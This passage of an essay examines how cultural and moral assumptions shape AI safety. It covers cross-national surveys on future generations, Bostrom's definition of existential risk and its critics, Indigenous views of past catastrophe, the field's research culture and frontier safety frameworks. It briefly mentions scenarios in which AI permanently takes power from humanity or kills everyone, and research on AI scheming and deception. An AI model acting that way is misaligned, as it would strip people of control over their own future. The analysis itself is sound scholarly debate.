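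About 9% of respondents found no argument for the climate tax persuasive. Many of them had approved of the principles earlier, and 18% of them mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of everyone else. Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that such people mostly object to the use of a tax rather than to the ethics, which seems right. But respondents only chose arguments and never said whether they would accept the tax. They also had to imagine that their country was the only one in the world, so they couldn't object that other countries would keep polluting. For both reasons, more people might reject the tax in a real vote.

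### Poorer people and poorer countries

People who struggle to pay for food this month have good reason to think less about the next century. In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern and the Future*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues looked for this effect across countries and among individuals.

The first analysis compared up to 144 countries on two indices. One measures long-term orientation, meaning how far a society's values and education prepare it for the future. The other, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, combines environmental, economic and social indicators of how well a country provides for later generations. Poorer and more unequal countries scored lower on both. A rise of 0.1 on a poverty index that ran from 0 to about 0.6 was associated with a drop of 6 points out of 100 in long-term orientation and 7 in solidarity.

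The solidarity index is a poor measure of what people feel. A country can score low because it can't afford the policies, even if its citizens care as much as anyone. The index also includes the measure of income inequality that Law and colleagues used as a predictor, so, as they acknowledge, some of the link between inequality and solidarity results from this overlap.

Their first evidence on individuals comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which questioned 123,502 people in 34 European countries and regions between 2009 and 2011. Respondents said how far they agreed that their society needs "to reform to benefit future generations", even if that meant "some sacrifices now". They also placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. Agreement was 0.047 points higher on a four-point scale with each step up the ladder, so the top and bottom steps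 differed by about 0.4 points. The gap was wider in more equal countries.

During Europe's debt crisis, "reform" and "sacrifices" often meant cuts to pensions and public services. Poorer people depended most on both, and could oppose the cuts without caring less about their grandchildren.

In the third study, researchers gave 1,264 Americans points worth $5, $10 or $20, which they could keep or donate to charities that protect future generations. The researchers carried out the decisions of ten randomly chosen participants with real money. For each step up the social ladder, people gave about 2 percentage points more of their allotment. The size of the allotment didn't affect the share they gave, so a brief windfall didn't have the same effect as lasting advantage. But the game offered no charity for people alive today, so better-off participants may have been more willing to give to charity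 of any kind.

Within Europe and the United States, people who see themselves as lower in society show somewhat less concern for the future. But in the seven-country survey, people in India and South Africa expressed more concern than people in the richer United States, France and Japan. Poverty can't explain this greater concern, because the highest average came from the Emirates, which are about as rich per head as France.

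### Who answers, and what the questions mean

Over 80% of the Indian and Chinese respondents to the seven-country survey had a degree, and over 80% lived in cities. Only two respondents in China and two in the United Arab Emirates were 65 or older. Researchers can use statistical adjustment to compare graduates with non-graduates who joined an online panel, but they can't use it to learn the views of people outside the survey, such as a farmer in Bihar who has never seen it.

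Western-style education is unlikely to explain the support these surveys found, although a critic could argue that respondents learned Western ideas through it. In the seven-country survey, having a degree made no clear difference to how strongly people endorsed the principles, and Oromo and Māori traditions of care for later generations did not come from modern universities. Testing the critic's explanation would require better samples.

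Differences between countries' scores are less reliable than the finding that most people in each country agree. In the five-country experiment, participants in the Philippines and Argentina scored higher on the inventory than those in Australia and the United Kingdom. But Law and colleagues recruited the Australians and Britons through Prolific and everyone else through another platform, Besample, so some of the difference may come from who joins each platform.

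People in different countries may also use the scale differently. A Filipino might mark 80 where a Briton who is equally concerned about future people marks 70. Researchers check for this with tests of measurement invariance. The inventory passed the first test, which checks whether the statements form the same pattern in each country. Stricter tests check whether each statement reflects the underlying attitude equally strongly everywhere, and whether people with the same attitude give the same score. The inventory met only one of three criteria on each of these tests, so its averages are a poor basis for ranking countries by concern.

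That survey was entirely in English, and the researchers excluded people outside the English-speaking countries who failed a language check. Hiromitsu's team used each country's official languages, which let more people take part but made it harder to keep the meaning the same across languages. One principle is that "an entity that has authority over us" has entrusted us with nature and society. A respondent in Abu Dhabi may take this entity to be God and one in Lyon may take it to be the state, so they could give the same score to quite different beliefs.

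The survey questions also carry assumptions. Researchers in the American study of generations told participants that protecting the world for future generations was "a universal value that most people share" before asking how far it should reach. Anyone who doubted the obligation had to reject a value just described as universal. One item in the inventory combines two goals, reducing extinction risks and promoting sustainable development goals, as things we should do to ensure humanity's long-term survival. Someone who wants clean water and schools but has no opinion on extinction can't answer the two parts separately. The inventory comes from researchers who study how to increase concern for future people, and *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* is part of research on "legal longtermism", the view that law should help the long-term future go well. Researchers who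 doubt longtermism might have asked about trade-offs, such as how many living people a respondent would leave without medicine to help people in the year 3000.

Even a perfect survey could show only what people believe, and a majority can be wrong, as it was in 1959 when about two thirds of Swiss men who voted in a national referendum rejected votes for women. Agreement between people in Delhi and Paris is some evidence for a moral view, because they probably didn't learn it from the same source, but people everywhere may share a mistake. None of these surveys recorded how respondents would answer the philosophical objections to counting future people.

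## Existential risk and the idea of one humanity

A person needs no theory about future people to fear that everyone will die. But the term AI safety researchers often use for this danger, "existential risk", covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

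### Extinction and lost potential

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable because humanity could recover, though he stressed that this wouldn't make it acceptable.

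In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so extinction has a slightly unusual meaning in the paper. If people changed into very different beings who lived well, he wouldn't necessarily call it a catastrophe. He thinks that permanently ruling out such a change might be a catastrophe.

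Applying the part about potential requires a view of what humanity's potential is. A billion people might live in farming towns for the next billion years, healthy and treating one another as equals, with technology never much more advanced than today's. Bostrom would class this as "permanent stagnation", one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe, because humanity would have survived without reaching technological maturity. He defines that as having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

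The farming world would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, which is also Bostrom's most cautious estimate of how many extinction would destroy. He would still count this future as a catastrophe, because mature technology could support astronomically more lives, and longer and more fulfilling ones. The townspeople might answer that they already live well. Someone who cares most about equality, or about ties to a particular place, could agree with them, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

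One standard in Bostrom's 2002 paper favours the townspeople. Bostrom describes a terminal outcome as one that kills people or radically reduces their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". People who aspire to farm have lost nothing by that standard. But in the same paper he also counts as an existential disaster any future in which humans survive but can never become "posthuman", with much greater abilities and longer lives.

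In the 2013 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that the seriousness of a risk depends on how we evaluate outcomes. He sets out a simple evaluation in which lives usually have positive value, their value adds up, and it makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet. He adds that these assumptions could be relaxed. Later writers often use a shorter definition that omits these assumptions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines an existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", a phrase familiar from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

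### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

The best-known criticism of these definitions came from two researchers inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. The 2024 book version gives the argument about values in full:

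1. The field's founding approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of welfare.
2. For someone who holds all three, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the future value it prevents. The field's founders defined existential risk by that loss.
3. Most people alive today don't hold this combination of views.
4. The definition affects which risks researchers look for and which policies they recommend.
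5. Researchers who speak about humanity as a whole are therefore relying on the values of a small and powerful minority.

Cremer and Kemp call this combination the "techno-utopian approach". They describe it as an ideal type, so they don't claim that everyone in the field accepts all of it.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence for the third step is thin. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, but this shows only who joined. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. Their example of stagnation is more persuasive. Bostrom includes stagnation among his four kinds of existential catastrophe and treats all four as comparably serious, but few people would put a fair and sustainable world that lasts a billion years in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.

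Ord responds to this problem by leaving open what humanity's potential consists of. He treats it as the whole set of futures available to us, and proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that researchers need some idea of our potential before they can identify threats to it. Ord already counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp see no reason why someone who values freedom or virtue above technology has to agree.

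A defender of Ord can say that people who want different futures can still agree to prevent an asteroid strike, because it would remove nearly every future that anyone wants. Cremer and Kemp accept this about extinction and allow that there may be other futures, such as a nuclear winter, that almost nobody would choose. But keeping every option open is impossible when options conflict. A permanent worldwide ban on genetic enhancement would close off the posthuman future, while allowing enhancement might make it impossible for later generations to live in a world without enhanced people. A government can't use Ord's definition to decide which of these losses is worse.

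Another reply is that many moral views give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. Ord appeals to future welfare, but also to what we owe earlier generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain concern about extinction but not the claim that the far future outweighs the present. This seems right. Mbonda's duty to keep the chain of generations unbroken is one such reason.

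Some effective altruists also object to making the field more democratic, arguing that donors who needed public approval could rarely fund neglected problems because most voters have not yet noticed them. This is a good objection to holding a vote on every grant, but it is weaker against Cremer and Kemp's broader claim that it is dangerous to rely on a single unusual view when deciding which risks everyone should bear. Cremer and Kemp state that a view's unpopularity doesn't make it false.

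### What a narrower term would change

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different societies. A scientist could then estimate the probability that a pathogen kills everyone without deciding whether the farming world would be a tragedy. The separation would also prevent people from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure includes other losses.

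The choice of definition also matters for AI policy. Suppose a world government permanently banned advanced AI, and humanity never found another route to technological maturity. Bostrom would have to count this as an existential catastrophe, and his 2013 paper mentions a stable global regime that blocks technological change as one way such a catastrophe could happen. Someone concerned only with extinction could regard the ban as a great success, even though humanity lost some useful inventions. They wouldn't have this disagreement about a temporary pause.

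Researchers who borrow the term without Bostrom's argument are therefore plausibly making a cultural assumption when they equate potential with technological maturity. Bostrom defends this view in his papers, so it is not a cultural assumption there. Many traditions have reasons to reject it, but replacing it would make little difference to a researcher whose main worry is that AI will kill everyone.

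Separating the subjects doesn't remove value judgements from decisions. A government that knows the risk of extinction is 1% must still decide how much to spend on reducing it. The narrower term also leaves out an outcome that many AI safety researchers fear, in which people survive but permanently lose power to machines. Those researchers would have to explain why this outcome is so bad, which Cremer and Kemp would probably consider an improvement.

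### Unequal exposure

A threat to "humanity" sounds like a threat that everyone faces equally. Risk analysts often multiply three factors instead:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A worldwide crop failure may kill a family that already spends most of its income on imported food, but it is a minor problem for a family with savings in a country with full grain stores.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) question who gets to speak for everyone. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do today. Jecker and colleagues object that the longtermists who claim this universal standpoint come mostly from the technology industry and effective altruism. People in other traditions often begin with duties to family and community, and Jecker and colleagues think *ubuntu* permits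 some partiality towards people alive now. They add that if AI killed everyone, it would not wrong the people who therefore never existed.

That last point counts against longtermism, but not against worrying about extinction, since eight billion people would certainly be wronged if AI killed them. Jecker and colleagues want people to take the risk seriously alongside harms such as algorithmic bias and misinformation. They also complain that most discussions of existential risk from AI ignore other dangers to humanity, but the 2023 statement on AI risk that they quote mentions pandemics and nuclear war in its only sentence.

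Critics worry mainly that dramatic warnings about existential risk from AI take attention away from present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk from AI were no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but donors and legislators have limited budgets and may behave differently.

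*Big bang, low bar* answers a similar complaint published in *Nature* with the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Jecker and colleagues could accept this as a reason to investigate a risk, but the principle doesn't settle how much to spend on that risk.

### Whose harm becomes a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro make a stronger charge, following Sylvia Wynter's critique of Western ideas of humanity. They argue that whether AI safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. They quote the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

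Tegmark's remark is true but doesn't show that preventing extinction should come first. A woman with a 1% chance of having a fatal disease should see a doctor, and she also has good reason to leave a violent husband today.

Silva and Oduro's own data partly fit a different explanation: researchers who leave out Black people are often leaving out everyone else as well, because they write about how models behave rather than who gets hurt. More than a third of the 2,182 safety papers they counted described no harm of any kind in the title or abstract. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

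This explanation doesn't cover the 246 safety papers that do mention harm to people, none of which mentions Black communities. If they mentioned them as often as the ethics papers that discuss such harm, about six would. The study's definitions explain some of this gap, and six papers is a small number. Research on filters that remove toxic language is a more telling example. Several studies found that these filters harm speakers of African American English, and those studies appeared as ethics research even though the filters were safety measures. A developer who calls a filter a safety measure should treat its errors as a safety problem too.

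### A catastrophe in the past

Stories about climate change usually place the collapse of society in the future. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that these stories can erase Indigenous peoples, whose societies colonial violence has already transformed. In an interview with For The Wild, *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, he says his people's ancestors would have seen today's landscape as a dystopia as extreme as those in Hollywood films.

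Other Indigenous writers make the same point. MediaCommons' *On Indigenous Futurism* discusses an essay in which the novelist Rebecca Roanhorse writes that Indigenous people have already survived an apocalypse. Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism* quotes the scholar Grace Dillon on adapting to a "post–Native Apocalypse world".

In 2019 the geographer Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 55 million Indigenous people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, died in the Americas between the arrival of Europeans and 1600. Cremer and Kemp mention the loss of 10% of humanity as a typical threshold for a global catastrophe. These deaths would come close to meeting it, even without counting what happened to the survivors' societies.

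Bostrom wrote in 2002 that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst past disasters were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He meant that they had not much changed the total amount of happiness or suffering, or the species' long-term fate. He did consider the Americas, and gave the annihilation of "several Indian nations" as an example of a local terminal risk. But Whyte's argument is a reason to distrust the perspective of humankind as a whole, because a nation can disappear without visibly changing the total amount of happiness or suffering.

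Whyte writes about climate change rather than AI, but his argument undermines the common picture in which humanity has been safe so far and now faces its first real threat. His argument gives no reason to think a future catastrophe is less likely.

### Three test cases

We can compare the definitions by applying them to three imaginary futures. In the first, every human dies. In the second, war and famine kill billions of people in poorer countries, while rich states keep their industries and recover. In the third, the world is peaceful and prosperous, but one people of 50,000 has lost its rivers, its language and the customs that depended on them. Its descendants live comfortably in cities.

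The table applies Bostrom's definition, then Ord's, then the narrower term that Cremer and Kemp recommend for scientific work. The last row applies a broad definition that somebody might draw from Whyte's argument, though he doesn't propose it.

| What counts as existential | Everyone dies | Collapse spares rich states | One people's way of life ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or failure to reach its potential, understood as technological maturity | Yes, unless intelligent successors flourish | No, if the survivors recover | No |
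| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with "potential" undefined | Yes | Depends on what the survivors can still achieve | Probably not |
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent destruction of any people's world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exception in the first row matters for AI. If a machine killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would continue, and a follower of Bostrom would have to ask whether that life's future was desirable. Cremer and Kemp object that this is no longer the study of human extinction. Most people would call the killing a catastrophe whatever the machine did afterwards.

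Bostrom's definition of existential risk can leave out very large disasters, such as a collapse that spares rich states. In 2002 he wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, though it might be terminal for the cities it hit. Twenty years later, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after such a war could kill more than two billion people worldwide. Even a war that deadly would not be existential under Bostrom's definition if the survivors recovered.

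Bostrom suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By that definition, the deaths of two billion people could be part of an OK outcome. On his cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in five million would do as much good as saving those two billion people.

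Longtermists have a reason to prevent such a war anyway, because a damaged world might be more likely to destroy itself later. Ord calls such dangers "risk factors". But on this reasoning, two billion deaths matter mainly because of what might follow them. Cremer and Kemp add that nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes humanity would recover from, so they doubt that researchers can clearly distinguish existential catastrophes from others.

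The loss of one people's way of life is a harder case for AI safety than it first appears. If AI permanently took power from humanity, many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe, even if the AI kept everyone fed and entertained. Carlsmith, for instance, was 95% sure that a permanent loss of power would be one. If losing control of their future would be a catastrophe for eight billion comfortable people, it is hard to see why it was not one for a people of 50,000. The researchers can answer that eight billion is far more people, which is a good reason to give the larger loss more weight, but not to treat the smaller one as a different kind of event.

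Using "existential" for both, however, would obscure a useful distinction. Whyte (2016), in *Our Ancestors’ Dystopia Now*, describes how Indigenous conservationists sustain particular plants and animals, learning from relationships their communities have had with them for generations. Some of what colonisers damaged can be restored because descendants survived to do it, whereas after extinction nobody could restore anything. The term "extinction risk" expresses that difference without implying that every other loss is bearable.

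### Concern that needs no posthuman ideal

If everyone died, more than four fifths of the dead would be in low- and middle-income countries. Anyone who thinks those people's lives matter has a reason to prevent extinction. The argument doesn't require believing in posthumans, settling space or adding up the welfare of people who may never exist. Scott Alexander similarly argued in 2022 that people who expect AI to kill them and their families soon don't need longtermism to be worried.

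Cremer and Kemp largely agree with this conclusion. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. The reply therefore answers critics who treat all concern about extinction as a transhumanist project. It doesn't justify the rest of Bostrom's definition, since nobody in the farming world would die of stagnation.

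The argument from living people also supports less drastic action, because it puts eight billion lives at stake instead of 10¹⁶ or more. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* that strong longtermism, taken to the extreme, could permit people to harm or destroy large parts of humanity for the sake of enough future lives. Such harm is much harder to justify when the argument counts only people alive today.

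Even if an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, preventing it would burden some people more than others. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. A nation that foreign powers have invaded for its supposed benefit could reasonably ask who would decide that a risk was major. Delaying AI can also harm people. Jecker and colleagues mention two new antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI, and slowing the technology might mean fewer such drugs.

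The benefits of AI are shared unequally. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access. If companies build a system that might kill everyone, a farmer there bears the same risk as their shareholders, with less to gain and no say in the decision. She could object that this is unjust even if the human population were never going to grow.

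## How the assumptions shape AI safety priorities

Almost any moral view gives a reason to prevent extinction, but people still have to decide which research to fund, which harms count as safety problems and when a company should hold back a model. Cultural assumptions can influence those decisions, as can profit, national security and how much easier some research is than other research.

### From an idea to a research agenda

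*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how ideas from effective altruism and longtermism developed into the field of AI safety. It covers both what people in the field believe and their epistemic culture, meaning the shared practices by which a community produces claims and decides which to accept.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography in which the team observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The abstract of Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists four areas the team studied: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prizes.

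Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student. She reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, finds the community's forums, chooses a career that might reduce the risk from AI and joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. The people who recommended books to her also advised her on her career and now review her ideas, so she will seldom hear anyone dispute a premise they all share.

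80,000 Hours, the best-known source of career advice, is an effective altruist organisation that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A student who follows its ranking also adopts its view of how much future people matter.

According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and readers vote posts and comments up or down, with votes from users with a good record counting for more. This keeps out a lot of lazy argument, but it also gives the most influence to people whose earlier posts pleased the readership. A good criticism of a shared premise may therefore get little attention even if no one tries to suppress it.

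Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities on questions like when the first general AI will arrive. The people who write these questions could just as easily ask how many people a government algorithm will wrongly refuse benefits next year. In a community that likes numbers, people find it easier to discuss dangers that already have a numerical estimate.

Safety researchers publish much of their work on forums and company websites, without journal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers have left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation as one disadvantage, citing Ahmed and colleagues.

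Prizes are the fourth mechanism. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its probabilities about AI. FTX collapsed two months later, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. One of its first prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates show no sign that markets expect transformative AI soon, and another went to a critic of a standard argument for a sudden loss of control. Funders did pay people to disagree with them, but the contests asked about probabilities, which left little room for critics who think such probabilities are meaningless.

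An ethnography can show how assumptions spread, but not how many researchers encounter them or whether those researchers would otherwise have chosen different work. Most fields have forums, prizes and career advice, but Ahmed and colleagues claim more specifically that members of this community move into technology companies, universities and policy organisations and keep influencing the debate from there. A survey could test this by asking safety researchers how they first encountered the arguments about AI, then comparing the priorities of those who encountered them through the community with the priorities of those who didn't.

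### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

If the community is as self-contained as Ahmed and colleagues suggest, its members should seldom write papers with people who study bias or privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

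score = safety keyword matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A total of 2,874 papers scored 1 (pure safety), 2,959 scored 0 (pure ethics) and only 609 scored in between.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, either safety or ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

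The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Authors get their labels from their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label simply because they share a paper. Comparing the result with random labels doesn't correct for this. Roytburg and Miller themselves classified 51% of the authors in the network as having a mixed record.

They also call the links between the fields fragile, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. With random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few prolific people with many co-authors, as happens in many sciences.

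Counts of co-authors can't show why people don't work together. *Studying People to Study AI* mentions four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical attempts to bridge the two fields. Any of the first three could produce the same map of co-authorship.

Silva and Oduro found that, across ten conferences, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers for the first time. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research grew mostly without displacing ethics research, although ethics lost ground at the general machine learning and language conferences.

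### What "AI safety" includes

Whether a paper on biased loan decisions counts as AI safety research depends on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad one, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but use a narrower one in practice. Some restrict the field to catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for hazards, estimate how likely they are and manage the risk.

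Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and it should help to reduce harm.
2. Both narrower definitions leave out typical projects. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, is as useful against everyday errors as against catastrophes. Philosophical work on whether AI would seek power doesn't use engineering methods.
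3. A field that ranks projects only by how much harm they prevent will prevent more harm than one that excludes some of them in advance.
4. The broad definition is therefore better for both purposes.

The second premise is persuasive. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training data contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe two papers that report similar experiments on present models, but only one claims to help with future models. Under the catastrophic definition, only that paper is safety research, although the experiments are equally informative. People who already accept the definition are the most likely to add the claim.

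The third premise is close to true by definition, but it obscures the difficulty of comparing harms. Ranking a wrongly refused loan against a tiny change in the risk of extinction requires a probability, a moral weight and a view about future people. A longtermist could accept the broad definition and still give every dollar to preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for this. They say that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm, but they suspect, without offering a calculation, that it wouldn't.

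Their definition would still change who takes part. They want one set of conferences for both kinds of research, no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside companies, and funders who will support projects that never mention catastrophe. Some AI research would remain outside the definition, such as work on whether a company's power over its users is legitimate, because that question is about authority rather than harm.

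AI safety has already broadened somewhat. *Studying People to Study AI* says that the field responded to criticism of its ties to effective altruism by including technical work on governance and research on the wider systems in which people use AI. Some critics have also moved closer to the field. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

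### Which harms have thresholds

Definitions have practical consequences once companies write them into frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangers a developer will monitor and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. The table draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with two examples from Silva and Oduro.

| Harm | How developers' frameworks treat it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Most cover it |
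| Advanced cyberattacks | Most cover it |
| Advanced autonomous behaviour | Most cover it |
| Harmful manipulation | Several developers added it in 2025 |
| Unlawful discrimination at scale | A minority cover it, including NVIDIA and Cohere |
| Child sexual exploitation | A minority cover it |

As Silva and Oduro point out, most frameworks contain no threshold that would activate safeguards if a model systematically disadvantaged Black people in housing, hiring or the courts. Companies may still test for bias under other policies.

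OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* prioritizes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A hiring model that rejects qualified Black applicants does plausible and measurable harm, which can be severe. But employers discriminated long before AI, and a company can correct its model later, so this harm would probably fail the last two criteria.

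The five criteria aren't neutral, although none of them mentions future people and a nuclear regulator might choose something similar. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. A patient who dies without that care suffers an irremediable harm, so the irremediability criterion must be about what a society can repair. Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal risks has the same effect at a larger scale.

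OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that a risk category can be dropped and later restored. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The later *Preparedness Framework* tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's subsequent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, covered harmful manipulation and loss of control. The most obvious reason for the return is that EU rules require developers to assess harmful manipulation.

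Anthropic's safety policy before its 2026 rewrite is harder to explain by culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for leaving out loss of control and persuasion, and gave it 38% for how well it identified known risks. A critic might have expected the policy to put loss of control first, because several of the company's early investors were close to effective altruism. The policy did have a threshold for AI systems that do AI research on their own, which partly addresses loss of control.

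### What $1 billion might buy

Nobody has measured how safety spending affects the risk of extinction, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose $1 billion lowers that risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the money saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each. If the reduction is ten times smaller, each life costs about $12,200.

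| Reduction in extinction risk | Living people only | Cost per life | Cost per life with 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 820,000 lives | $1,220 | $0.00000000001 |
| 0.001 points | 82,000 lives | $12,200 | $0.0000000001 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,200 lives | $122,000 | $0.000000001 |

GiveWell's estimates for its top charities are mostly between about $3,000 and $8,000 per life saved, depending on the charity and the country. Counting only people alive today, AI safety costs less per life saved than these charities in the first row and more in the second. At $5,000 per life, the two are equal if $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,000. A donor can use these figures to accept or reject AI safety without taking a position on longtermism.

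Counting 10²⁴ future people removes this sensitivity, as it did with Greaves and MacAskill's figures. AI safety then comes out ahead in every row by a factor of trillions.

The reduction in risk combines two guesses, the size of the risk and the share of it that the money removes. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38% and the median expert put it at 3%. To match GiveWell's charities at $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion would have to remove about 0.6% of the risk on the superforecaster's estimate, or 0.08% on the expert's. Forecasters have argued about the size of the risk, but there is hardly any evidence on the share that money can remove.

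Two corrections favour the bed nets. Many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe in, say, 2090, so this argument is strongest for dangers in the next few decades. Bed nets also mostly save small children, who gain more years of life than the average victim of extinction would lose. Neither correction is likely to change the result by a factor of ten, which is the difference between the first two rows.

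Governments get a different answer because they don't usually compare their safety spending with the cheapest ways a donor can save lives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if it counts only the present generation.

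American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. In the second row, where donors should prefer bed nets, the same $1 billion saves about 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, a benefit worth $34 billion at $10 million per life. Even in the third row, the benefit to Americans is $3.4 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also think cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for a democracy than strong longtermism, which could require extreme sacrifices from people now. But cost-benefit analysis assumes that the value of preventing a death can be derived from what people will pay for safety. This makes the value much lower in poor countries, even though people there would face the same extinction.

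Priorities in this example don't depend mainly on longtermism. Showing that future people don't count would remove only the last column, not the whole case for AI safety. A donor would still have to choose between the first row and the second, which requires credences accurate enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption that credences are this accurate. Of the assumptions in this dispute, that one most affects whether AI safety deserves the next billion dollars.

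### Other explanations for the same priorities

Companies have a financial interest in which harms count as safety problems. A threshold for discrimination might force a company to withdraw a product that already earns money, while a threshold for biological weapons costs little until a model comes near it. Money may influence researchers as well. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the journal issue in which Ahmed and colleagues published. The editors think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

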